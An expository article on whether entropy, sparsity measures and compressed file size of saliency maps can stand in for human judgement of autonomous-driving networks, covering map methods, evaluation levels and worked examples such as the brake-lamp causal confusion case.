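# Can entropy and compressibility of saliency maps stand in for human judgement of driving networks?

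## Driving networks, saliency maps and the meaning of "interpretable"

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, or a drawing of the traffic scene, into steering, braking or a planned path. Engineers usually train it on recordings of human drivers. They can learn almost nothing about why the car braked from reading the very large set of numbers that training produces, so researchers often publish saliency maps with their networks. A saliency map is an image-shaped grid of scores for how much each region of the input mattered to the output, usually shown as a heatmap over the road scene.

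*Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) lists several groups that can use such explanations: passengers, who must decide how far to trust the car; engineers, who look for its faults; and the courts, regulators and insurers who must settle responsibility after a crash. Testing whether a map helps any of them takes participants, time and money. Some researchers instead report a proxy metric, a number computed from the map that stands in for a measurement on people. This may be the map's entropy, which is low when the scores concentrate on few positions, its sparsity, or its compressed file size. Whether these proxies can confirm or replace human judgement of a driving network depends a good deal on what "interpretable" means, and also on the kind of network and the kind of map.

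### What the network takes in and puts out

The self-driving cars of the 2000s mostly used a chain of separate modules for sensing, forecasting, planning and control, and an engineer could inspect what passed from one module to the next. An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single network. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that takes a single frame from a front-facing camera and outputs the inverse turning radius, 1/r, which is zero on a straight course and grows in size as the turn tightens. Five convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and record where each learned pattern occurs in grids called feature maps. Three further layers combine the results into the steering number. The team trained PilotNet on frames paired with the human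 driver's steering, and added altered frames that simulate a car off-centre or askew, paired with steering that would return it to the middle of the lane. PilotNet has no hard boundary between the part that recognises things and the part that steers, so an engineer has no obvious intermediate result to read.

A mid-to-mid network plans the car's path and leaves perception and control to other systems. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes one built at Waymo. A perception system first turns raw sensor data into a stack of top-down images showing the road layout, recent traffic-light states, speed limits, the intended route, other road users as plain boxes, and the car's own current and past positions. From these, the network outputs a series of future positions with headings and speeds, which a controller converts into steering and acceleration. Because the input is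 a drawn scene, the team could nudge the recorded car out of its lane and redraw the scene to match, which would be difficult with camera footage, and could test the network in simulation before it drove a real car. Hybrids also exist, such as end-to-mid networks, which go from raw sensor data to a path.

The two designs pose different problems for saliency maps. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) points out that neighbouring pixels in a camera image mix several scene elements together, so a viewer has to guess whether a bright patch refers to the cyclist, the kerb or the shadow between them. In a drawn scene, the patch falls on a box that the perception system has already labelled. But the map covers only the driving network's part of the work. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, there is no box for the map to highlight, and the map will still look sensible.

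### Making the map

Most methods come from research on image classifiers, which assign a score to each possible label ("dog", "tiger cat"). Gradient maps are the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score near a given image $I_0$ by a linear function, $S(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel at $I_0$. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$ or, for a colour image, the largest such value across the channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. For a driving network, the steering output replaces the label's score. The map then shows where a tiny change in brightness would change the steering most, but not what the car would do if a pedestrian were absent from the scene. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy (*Introduction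 to Computer Vision*, 2026).

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. It takes the derivative of the score $y$ with respect to each feature map $A^k$ and averages it over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

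It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which software enlarges to the size of the image. They note that $y$ can be any differentiable output, so the method also applies to steering. But if positive values mean a right turn, setting negative totals to zero discards whatever pushed the car to the left.

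Perturbation maps need no derivatives. The researcher covers one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the output changed, and repeats this for every patch. The method is slow because each patch requires a new run, but its meaning is clear, and Selvaraju and colleagues check their own maps against it. However, an image with a blank square may resemble nothing in the training data, so some of the change in output can come from the square itself.

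Learned attention maps differ in kind because their scores are part of the network and are learned during its training. In Kim and Canny (2017), *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, a camera-to-steering network divides its features into a grid of 10 by 20 positions. A small sub-network assigns each position a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, with all 200 weights adding up to 1, and the network multiplies each position's features by its weight before computing the steering. A position with weight zero therefore contributes nothing to the features that the later layers receive. A large weight lets a position's features through, but the later layers may not use them. For example, Kim and Canny note that attention weights are high for trees and bushes in places where road signs commonly occur, although the foliage need not affect the steering. They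 therefore group the attention into blobs, mask each blob in turn and delete from the map those whose masking leaves the output unchanged.

These are not the only methods. PilotNet's own map, for instance, comes from averaging the feature maps in each layer and multiplying the averages together from the top layer down to the input. But they are enough to show that the same network and frame can produce a speckle of bright pixels with one method and a smooth blob with another, with quite different entropies. A proxy score therefore depends on both the network and the map method. Comparing two driving networks by the entropy of their maps requires using the same method for both, which is hard with learned attention because changing the attention mechanism changes the network.

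### Ratings, understanding and faithfulness

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, sort the ways of evaluating such maps into questionnaires, tests of what people can do, and mathematical metrics. The first two measure different things, though people often use "interpretable" for both. Questionnaires measure rated interpretability, which is whether people say they understand an explanation, trust it or are satisfied with it. Tests give measured understanding, which is how well people perform on a task that requires understanding the network, such as predicting its output or picking out the cases it will get wrong. Kares and colleagues adopt a definition of satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, so satisfied users may be wrong about how well they understand.

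High ratings are not always a good sign, either. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, want explanations to match users' trust to what the car can do, which means lowering trust in a bad network.

A saliency map is faithful if it accurately shows what the network's output depends on, regardless of how a viewer responds to it. Researchers can test this directly. Bojarski and colleagues shifted the highlighted pixels of a road image sideways and confirmed that the steering changed much more than when they shifted the background. Selvaraju and colleagues expect a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, because a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the network, which nobody can take in. Zablocki and colleagues warn that people who produce explanations after training may select and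 tune them to persuade.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example that shows how much the three can differ. A network learns to brake from recordings of a human driver, and its input image includes the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver presses the brake. In the recordings, the lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the lamp is on. It reaches a low training error but fails on the road, where no human driver presses the brake to light the lamp.

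Suppose an engineer shows people a saliency map of this network for a frame with a pedestrian in the road and the lamp lit. In one version of the map, the bright spot is on the pedestrian. Viewers would probably rate this map highly because a good driver would look there. But the map is unfaithful, and anyone who relies on it will predict that the car will stop for the next pedestrian. A second version is faithful and has the spot on the lamp. A viewer who works out what this implies can predict the failure, yet may still rate the map poorly because the spot looks like a glitch. Another viewer may conclude that the network is monitoring its own brakes, and rate the map highly without understanding the network.

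The two maps have the same shape, one small bright spot on a dark field. Spatial entropy ignores where the spot lies, so it is the same for both.

De Haan and colleagues offer the brake lamp as an illustration, but similar faults occur in practice. Bansal and colleagues found that a network with access to the car's past motion can "cheat" by extrapolating from it. It may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car has already begun to slow down, and then never stop at one when it drives by itself. They countered this by hiding the past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a photorealistic driving simulator where a network with access to its past path did better on held-out recordings than one without, but needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable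 Confounding* (2025) treats the brake lamp as the classic case of a recognised family of faults, the "latching problem". An engineer would hope to catch such faults with a saliency map, but a tidy map doesn't show that a network is free of them.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a system as interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to a human in terms the human understands. Because this definition depends on human understanding, some evaluations measure interpretability more directly than others, and Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation.

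The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For a driving network, these users could be engineers who look for faults before a release, or safety drivers who must decide when to take over. The evaluation measures whether they do the job better with the explanation than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that humans write.

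Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three such tasks. In forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and must state the network's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what must change for the output to change. Forced choice gives rated interpretability and the two simulations give measured understanding, so a paper that reports "a human study" at this level may have measured either.

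Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher adopts a formal definition of interpretability, such as sparsity or low entropy, and scores networks by it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this most appropriate for model classes or regularizers (terms added in training to push a network towards some property) "that have already been validated, e.g. via human-grounded experiments". They give the example of a paper that shows its method to be sparser than the alternatives, and note that this assumes someone has run the human experiments that justify sparsity.

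The condition is advice, since it says "most appropriate", and they allow exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The ethical exception partly applies to takeovers on a public road, but it barely applies to showing people recorded video and asking whether the car is about to brake. The exception for immature methods fits early work on a new type of map better than a finished claim that one network is more interpretable than another. Kim and Bansal, for example, state that attention must be sparse, "i.e. low entropy", to be easily interpretable, but they report no human study. By the rule that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it, their entropy figures support the claim that the maps are sparser, but the claim that sparser maps are more interpretable needs evidence from people.

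### Corroboration and replacement

Kares and colleagues observe that some researchers treat metrics as a complement to user studies, while others hope that metrics could partly replace them. For driving networks, these are separate claims, and evidence that is sufficient for one may be useless for the other.

In the first, human ratings already exist and the proxy corroborates them. Suppose a team shows drivers the maps of networks A and B, and the drivers find A's clearer. The team then computes the entropy, finds it lower for A, and offers this as confirmation. The result supports the ratings only if the scores come from the same maps the drivers saw and the team decided in advance that lower entropy counts as clearer. Two networks are also too few, because a number unrelated to the ratings would put them in the same order half the time. The entropy must also provide evidence independent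 of the ratings, which is harder to achieve. If the drivers preferred A's map because it looked tidy, entropy measures the same tidiness again. The agreement would then show that the drivers reacted consistently to a visible feature of the maps, but not that they understood network A, and the brake-lamp case suggests that they might not.

In the second claim, the proxy replaces the human study, so entropy is the only evidence about the new network. If corroboration fails, researchers can still consult the ratings, but a replacement relies entirely on earlier research, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition applies in full. Someone must have measured both the proxy and the human outcome on a range of networks, and the relation must hold for networks outside that range, with the same map method and comparable scenes and viewers. The earlier research must also have measured the right outcome, because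 a proxy that predicts ratings can replace a rating study but not a test of whether people foresee the car's mistakes.

The measure may also become less reliable once designers aim for it. Kim and Bansal built their architecture to produce sparse maps. A relation between entropy and understanding found among networks not designed for sparsity might well be weaker among networks like theirs, and testing this would require a study that includes both kinds.

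## What entropy and compressibility measure

Kim and Bansal described low-entropy attention as easier to interpret. Five years earlier, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) made a similar argument about image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They reasoned that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant parts of an image, while a poor one also contains irrelevant detail and noise. Noise is hard to compress, so the good heatmap should make the smaller file. They called this property low complexity and measured it by both file size and entropy. These two measures can give conflicting results for the same map, and "entropy" refers to two different quantities.

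### Heatmaps as compressed files

Samek and colleagues compared three methods of making saliency maps. Sensitivity maps are the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Deconvolution sends a signal from the output back to the pixels through a reversed copy of the network, dropping negative values along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the pixels. It starts at the output and splits each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, so that the pixel scores $h_p$ add up to the output, $\sum_p h_p = f(x)$. A negative pixel score marks evidence against the label.

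The team applied all three methods to 5,040 images from each of three datasets: SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes, and ILSVRC2012, which contains mostly objects. They saved the heatmaps as PNG files and as JPEG files at quality 90. The average sizes in kilobytes were as follows. (The published table doesn't label the formats, but the order of the text puts PNG first. This also fits the sizes, because PNG keeps every pixel value and JPEG does not.)

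| Format | Dataset | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | SUN397 | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| PNG | ILSVRC2012 | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| PNG | MIT Places | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| JPEG | SUN397 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| JPEG | ILSVRC2012 | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| JPEG | MIT Places | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP produced the smallest files on every dataset, and its PNG was smaller than the other two for almost every image. Its maps also had the lowest complexity as measured by MATLAB's entropy function.

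File size was only an auxiliary criterion, however. The main one was a perturbation test. The researchers replaced the 9 by 9 pixel region that the heatmap ranked highest with random values, ran the classifier again, recorded how far the score had fallen, and went on to the next region until they had replaced 100 of them, or 15.7% of the image. The result is the average fall,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

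where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements and the angle brackets stand for the mean over all images. A larger value means that the heatmap found regions the classifier depended on. LRP came first here too and deconvolution second, so file size put the methods in the same order as a test of faithfulness.

This is limited evidence for the compression argument, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways and the three datasets are not independent trials, since the same methods recur in each. The comparison also varies the map method while keeping the classifier fixed. Someone who calls one driving network more interpretable than another because its maps have smaller files is varying the network and keeping the method fixed. Samek and colleagues did not compare networks by file size.

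They report no human participants either. They acknowledge that people can judge a heatmap intuitively, but they chose not to imitate that process because they wanted to know what mattered to the classifier. The only human judgement they report is their own impression of some example heatmaps, which they say agrees with the numbers. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the evaluation is functionally grounded.

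Samek and colleagues also show a heatmap that evenly covers the whole of a handwritten 3. It is neat and would compress very well, but they reject it as an explanation because it does not show which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8. They add that the evidence for a label need not sit in one place, and that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. City streets are cluttered, so if a driving network really uses the kerb, the lane markings, two parked vans and a cyclist, a map that highlights only those things will still cover a good part of the frame.

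### Entropy over positions

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, give the definition that comes closest to the everyday idea of a map that concentrates on a few things. Let $s_i$ be the score at position $i$ of a map with $N$ positions. They divide each absolute score by the total, which gives the position's fractional contribution, and take the entropy of these fractions:

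$$p_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|s_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

This quantity, spatial entropy, is zero when one position has the whole score and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all $N$ positions have equal scores, so lower values mean simpler maps. Bhatt and colleagues call it complexity. They want explanations to have low complexity, high faithfulness and low sensitivity to small changes in the input, and they do not propose judging explanations by complexity alone.

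The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. It gives the effective number of positions, which is how many equally bright positions would produce the same entropy. On Kim and Canny's attention grid of 200 positions, an entropy of 3.0 corresponds to about 20 positions and an entropy of 3.7 to about 40. A small difference in entropy can therefore mean that the highlighted area has doubled. These entropies use the natural logarithm; with base 2, they would be in bits and 1.44 times as large.

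Entropy values from maps of different resolution are not comparable because the maximum is $\ln N$, which is 5.3 for a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid and 10.8 for a gradient map of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging the Grad-CAM grid to 224 by 224 by repeating each cell raises the entropy by $\ln 256$, or about 5.5, although the picture is the same. Dividing the entropy by $\ln N$ does not fix this. If a map's score is spread evenly over one sixteenth of its area, the ratio is 0.33 on an 8 by 8 grid and 0.74 when the same map is enlarged to 224 by 224. The effective number of positions divided by $N$ is one sixteenth at both resolutions.

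Averaging saliency maps can also mislead, because the average can have much higher entropy than the individual maps. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations with scores $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but their mean, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the highest possible entropy for two features. Similarly, if a network processing video attends to one small spot that follows a cyclist across the road, each frame's map has low entropy but the average map has high entropy. Computing the entropy of the average map can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about this network than averaging the entropies of single frames.

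The absolute values in the formula also discard the direction in which each region steers the car, so a region that pushes the car to the left contributes as much to the entropy as one that pushes it equally hard to the right.

### Entropy over brightness values

MATLAB's function computes something else. According to the documentation, MathWorks' *Entropy of grayscale image*, the function counts how many pixels fall into each of 256 brightness bins and returns

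$$H_{\text{hist}} = -\sum_{b=1}^{256} q_b \log_2 q_b,$$

where $q_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. This is histogram entropy. It is zero when all pixels have the same brightness, whatever that brightness is, and reaches 8 bits when all 256 levels are equally common. Position plays no part in it. Nor does it measure concentration directly, since a map can have very few brightness levels and still be bright nearly everywhere.

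The formulas for spatial entropy and histogram entropy look almost the same, which probably explains why papers can use the word "entropy" without specifying which one. In spatial entropy, $p_i$ is a position's share of the total score, while in histogram entropy, $q_b$ is a brightness level's share of the pixels.

Histogram entropy also depends on how the software scales the scores before counting them. In *Get confused (twice) with entropy of grayscale image*, a question on MathWorks' user forum, Pavel describes passing the numbers 0 to 255 to the entropy function twice. The result was 8 when the numbers were stored as 8-bit integers and 0.0369 when they were stored as ordinary decimal numbers. The function's scale for decimal numbers runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so it counted everything from 1 to 255 as white. That left one black pixel and 255 white ones, which have an entropy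 of 0.0369 bits.

The entropy of a saliency map also depends on how its scores are scaled. Raw gradients are often tiny, and if they are all below about 0.002, they fall into the darkest bin and the entropy is zero. Most people would therefore rescale each map until its brightest pixel is white. But a single extreme pixel can then squeeze all the others into a few dark bins, lowering the entropy even when the rest of the map is full of noise.

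### The Gini index and the Hoyer measure

Researchers who speak of sparsity rather than entropy often use one of two other formulas. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compare them with thirteen alternatives. The Gini index comes from economics, where it describes how unequally people share wealth. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le c_{(2)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, and let $\lVert c \rVert_1$ be their sum. Then

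$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c\rVert_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\frac{1}{2}}{N}\right).$$

The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

The Hoyer measure and the Gini index are both zero for a constant map and rise as the map gets sparser. When the whole score sits on one of the map's $N$ positions, the Hoyer measure is 1 and the Gini index is $1 - 1/N$. Spatial entropy runs in the opposite direction, so a higher Gini index and a lower entropy usually reflect the same change.

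Hurley and Rickard test their fifteen measures against six requirements, several of which apply directly to saliency maps. Multiplying all scores by a constant, which is what turning up the contrast does, should not change the sparsity. Adding a constant to all scores, which puts a faint haze over the whole frame, should lower it. Adding zeros should raise it. Copying every score the same number of times, which is what enlarging by repetition does, should not change it. The Gini index meets all six requirements. The Hoyer measure fails only the one about copies, and by little when $N$ is large.

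Spatial entropy meets the criteria on the same list for changes in contrast and haze. But copying the scores raises it, as the enlarged Grad-CAM grid shows, and adding zeros does not change it. So if one camera's view includes a wide strip of sky to which the network gives no weight, the strip raises the map's Gini index but does not change its spatial entropy.

The requirement about copies does not apply when all images are the same size. For this reason, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies tiny changes to images that fool a classifier, uses both the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) uses the Hoyer measure because the Gini index is slow to compute on large images.

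The 2023 paper also states the assumption that the scores whose sparsity it measures all have the same sign. Its formula adds up the scores before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose half the cells in an 8 by 8 steering map score +1 and the other half −1. The sum is zero, so the formula returns 8/7, which is above the supposed maximum of 1, even though the map highlights every cell equally. Taking absolute values first gives the correct answer, zero.

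These measures can rank maps differently even when the maps are the same size. For example, on one 8 by 8 grid, a single cell has half of the total score and the other 63 cells share the rest equally, as a haze. On a second grid, 20 cells have equal scores and the others have none. The hazy map has lower spatial entropy (4.0 bits against 4.3) and a higher Hoyer value (0.86 against 0.50), so it is sparser by both measures, but it is less sparse by the Gini index (0.48 against 0.69). Attention weights often have such a haze because softmax, the function usually used to compute them, never returns exactly zero. No formula can determine whether viewers would find the bright cell in the haze clearer than the 20 clean cells.

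### Four maps on a small grid

Four hypothetical saliency maps of the same road scene illustrate the differences. The scene is divided into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and a pedestrian fills a block of 2 by 2 cells. The first map has its whole score on the pedestrian, a quarter in each cell. The second has the same block in an empty part of the sky. The third has the four bright cells scattered over the frame, and the fourth has the same score in all 64 cells.

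| Map | Spatial entropy | Effective cells | Histogram entropy | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the pedestrian | 2 bits | 4 | 0.34 bits | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Block in the sky | 2 bits | 4 | 0.34 bits | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Four scattered cells | 2 bits | 4 | 0.34 bits | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Constant map | 6 bits | 64 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

The spatial entropy of the maps with four bright cells is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Since 4 of their 64 cells are white and 60 are black, their histogram entropy is $\frac{1}{16}\log_2 16 + \frac{15}{16}\log_2\frac{16}{15} \approx 0.34$ bits. The constant map has the highest possible spatial entropy, $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, but its histogram entropy is zero because it has only one brightness level. It also compresses to the smallest file, since a compressor needs to store little more than one value and the image size.

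The maps with four bright cells get identical scores on every measure in the table, and the two brake-lamp maps get identical scores on spatial entropy. The measures ignore position by design. Hurley and Rickard treat it as a basic requirement that rearranging a set of values must not change its sparsity. A viewer, however, may see the scattered cells as four objects or as noise.

The formulas also use only the map as input. An engineer could draw the same map by hand, without running a network, and get the same numbers. A low entropy therefore cannot show that the network used the highlighted cells. Showing that requires a separate test, such as the perturbation test of Samek and colleagues.

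The constant map gives the pedestrian, the sky and the road the same weight, so a viewer learns nothing from it. Spatial entropy, the Gini index and the Hoyer measure all rank it last, as they should, but histogram entropy and file size rank it first. A researcher who picks the map with the "lowest entropy" will therefore get opposite answers depending on whether the software computes spatial or histogram entropy.

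Such a reversal can occur even when the map is not perfectly constant. Histogram entropy is the same for 4 white cells on black as for 60, whereas spatial entropy rises from 2 bits to 5.9. If a map has only two brightness levels and the bright cells cover less than half of the grid, the two entropies rise and fall together, which may be why confusing them does little harm in many comparisons. With more brightness levels, this no longer holds. A soft blob that fades through a hundred shades of grey looks tidier than a black-and-white speckle over half the frame, but it can have a higher histogram entropy because the speckle has at most 1 bit.

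Because Grad-CAM discards negative totals, it can produce an all-black map, with zero at every position, for a frame in which everything pushes the steering towards negative values. The map's histogram entropy is zero and its file is tiny, but its spatial entropy is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Programmers often avoid this error by adding a very small constant. If they add it to the sum in the denominator, the spatial entropy is zero, the best possible value, but if they add it to every position, the map becomes constant and gets the worst possible value.

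### Why the same map can give different file sizes

File size is the only one of these measures that depends on how the bright and dark pixels are arranged. The 256 brightness values from 0 to 255, used once each, form a smooth ramp from black to white when in order and noise when shuffled. Both versions have a histogram entropy of 8 bits and a spatial entropy of about 7.7 bits. But PNG can store each pixel as its difference from its neighbour, so the ramp becomes a long run of identical differences and compresses very well, while the noise hardly compresses at all. Scattered cells also tend to make a larger file than a compact block. In this respect file size is closer than entropy to what people mean by clutter. But it hardly distinguishes a block on a pedestrian from the same block in the sky, because moving a block changes the file size by a few bytes at most.

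The size of a compressed map also depends on the compressor. JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds off the fine ones more heavily. The quality setting determines how much it rounds. PNG discards no information. In data from Samek and colleagues, LRP's files are 13 to 16% smaller than those of the sensitivity method in PNG but 41 to 44% smaller in JPEG, even though the maps are the same. A statement such as "40% more compressible" therefore can't be interpreted without the format and the setting.

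The compressed size of a saliency map also depends on how the researcher draws it. A colour scale turns each score into three numbers, and a scale that runs from blue through green to red can change sharply between two neighbouring scores where a grey scale would change by one step. If the researcher lays the heatmap over the camera image, the file also contains the texture of the road. Spatial entropy avoids these problems if the researcher computes it from the raw scores, but some ways of scaling the scores still change it. Two positions with scores of 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.81 bits. Squaring the scores, as some methods do with gradients, gives 9 and 1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, even though the order of the positions stays the same.

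Smoothing and enlargement probably matter most in comparisons between map methods. A Grad-CAM map has 196 independent numbers however large the software draws it, while a gradient map of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, point out that the smooth regions in Grad-CAM maps are usually a side effect of the low-resolution layer the method starts from. The compressed file is then small because of the map method, and would be small for almost any network, good or bad.

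Kapishnikov and colleagues also use file size, but of a different image. They blur the input image, sharpen the regions that the saliency map ranks highest, and compress the result in the WebP image format. They use its file size relative to the original's to estimate how much information the sharpening restored. They then check whether the classifier recognises the partly blurred image. Location matters in this procedure because sharpening a pedestrian adds more to the file than sharpening a patch of plain sky, and because the network's response is part of the test. The phrase "by compressed size" in a paper's description of how saliency maps were evaluated may refer to this procedure or to that of Samek and colleagues, and the two measure different things.

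### The case for simple maps

It is still reasonable to care about these numbers because, as Bhatt and colleagues note, people cannot process much information at once. An explanation that gives some weight to every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. A safety driver who glances at a screen for a second will get little from a map with hundreds of bright specks, even if the network did depend on each of them.

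Kapishnikov and colleagues, citing earlier work on visualisation, state that people understand regions more easily than separate pixels and that cluttered pictures take more mental effort. They add that the number of highlighted pixels is a poor guide to how much a viewer learns. For example, viewers can easily recognise a cat from a line sketch but not from a patch of fur with the same number of pixels. If they are right, file size measures effort somewhat better than spatial entropy does, because it accounts for grain. But the sketch also shows that a viewer can learn more from thin, scattered edges than from a compact patch that would compress better.

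*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a 2022 survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues, defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands of its user. They cite user studies in which this effort strongly affected how useful explanations were. At least one of these, by Narayanan and colleagues, tested explanations written as if-then rules, whose lines and terms can be counted, and the result may not carry over to heatmaps. Subhash and colleagues call spatial entropy convenient to compute but leave open whether it agrees with how people think about complexity.

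The argument from limited attention is most convincing for large differences. It gives good reason to expect that a map with 10 effective positions is easier to take in than one with 5,000, but hardly any reason to expect that 10 are better than 14, and differences between two reasonable driving networks may well be that small. Below some level of complexity, a map must also get worse, because it leaves out things the network used. Subhash and colleagues warn that faithfulness can suffer when complexity drops too far, and they cite work in which smoothing a noisy map made it less faithful.

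One response is to measure simplicity and faithfulness together. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure by Nguyen and Martínez called effective complexity, which keeps the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, lets the others vary, and finds the smallest $k$ for which the network's expected loss stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$. For the network that brakes when the dashboard lamp is on, it would distinguish between two maps with the same entropy, one with its bright spot on the lamp and the other with its bright spot on the pedestrian. Keeping only the bright region of the first map preserves the braking. With the second map, the braking changes as soon as the lamp varies, so $k$ has to grow until the lamp is among the regions kept. The faithful map therefore scores better, which is an improvement on entropy. But the measure involves no viewer, so it doesn't measure whether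 anyone looking at the map would see the fault.

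## How driving papers use these measures

Driving researchers have measured the simplicity of their saliency maps by counting blobs, by spatial entropy and by the Gini index, and some have claimed simplicity without measuring it. They usually call the simpler map more interpretable, but few have asked people whether it is.

### Counting blobs

Kim and Canny measured how complex an explanation is by counting the separate blobs in an attention map. They used about 16 hours of video, mostly of highway driving in clear daytime weather. To find the blobs, they scattered random points over the attention maps of successive frames, with more points where the weights were high. They then grouped points that lay close together in space and time, and took the outline of each group as a blob. Finally, they deleted blobs as spurious if masking them made no real difference to the steering.

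This removed 62% of the blobs on recordings from the company Comma.ai and 58% on recordings from a Hyundai research centre. The figure of "about 60%" is therefore a share of blobs and does not directly measure entropy or file size.

The filter has the advantage of simplifying the map through a test of faithfulness, without favouring tidy maps for their own sake. It can still delete too much, because it masks one blob at a time. If a network can steer by either the left or the right lane line, masking one changes little while the other is visible, so the filter could remove both from the map even though the network needs at least one.

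If more than half of the blobs in a raw attention map have no effect on the steering, the map's entropy largely describes things the network doesn't depend on. Deleting those blobs can also raise the entropy. For example, if one spurious cell has 90% of a map's weight and 20 cells along a lane line share the remaining 10% equally, the map's effective number of positions is about 1.9. Removing the spurious cell raises that number to 20. The filtered map has fewer blobs and is more faithful, but it scores far worse on spatial entropy.

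How widely the attention spreads also depends partly on a design choice. Kim and Canny include a training setting that encourages the network to attend to wider parts of the image. Raising it from 0 to 20 changed the average steering error on the Comma.ai test recordings from 2.52 to 2.44 degrees, and a similar network without attention had an error of 2.54. Networks that steer about equally well can therefore have quite different maps, and a difference in entropy between two of them may reflect little more than this setting.

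Kim and Canny conclude that attention maps are suitable explanations and that the network relies on features human drivers also use. The masking test supports the claim that the network relies on these features, but they base the comparison with human drivers on their own reading of the maps and did not test it with participants.

### Waymo's Attentional Bottleneck

Kim and Bansal made sparsity a design goal for their network. They started from ChauffeurNet, the Waymo network that plans a path from a drawn top-down scene, and first added ordinary attention of the kind just described. The maps were vague, with weight on almost everything that might matter, and the planned paths became less accurate. They designed their own architecture, the Attentional Bottleneck, to fix both problems.

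The drawn scene covers 80 by 80 metres. A convolutional network turns it into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 128 features, so a cell stands for a square of 1.6 metres. Three sets of filters with different reach then examine each cell and its surroundings. A softmax turns their combined output into 2,500 attention weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. The network multiplies the features $f_i$ of each cell by its weight, attaches a code $v_i$ for the cell's position, passes the result through a small network $g$ and adds up the cells:

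$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{2500} g([\alpha_i f_i;\, v_i])$$

Everything the planner gets from this branch must fit into the single vector $z$, so training favors putting weight only on cells that help predict the path.

The shape of every lane in the scene doesn't fit well into such a list. Kim and Bansal found that forcing this kind of information through the bottleneck made either the maps dense or the driving worse. They therefore added another branch without attention or a bottleneck. It receives the dense parts of the scene, such as lane geometry and how the lanes connect, and gives the planner a full grid of features. The planner attaches $z$ to every cell of that grid and predicts ten future positions of the car.

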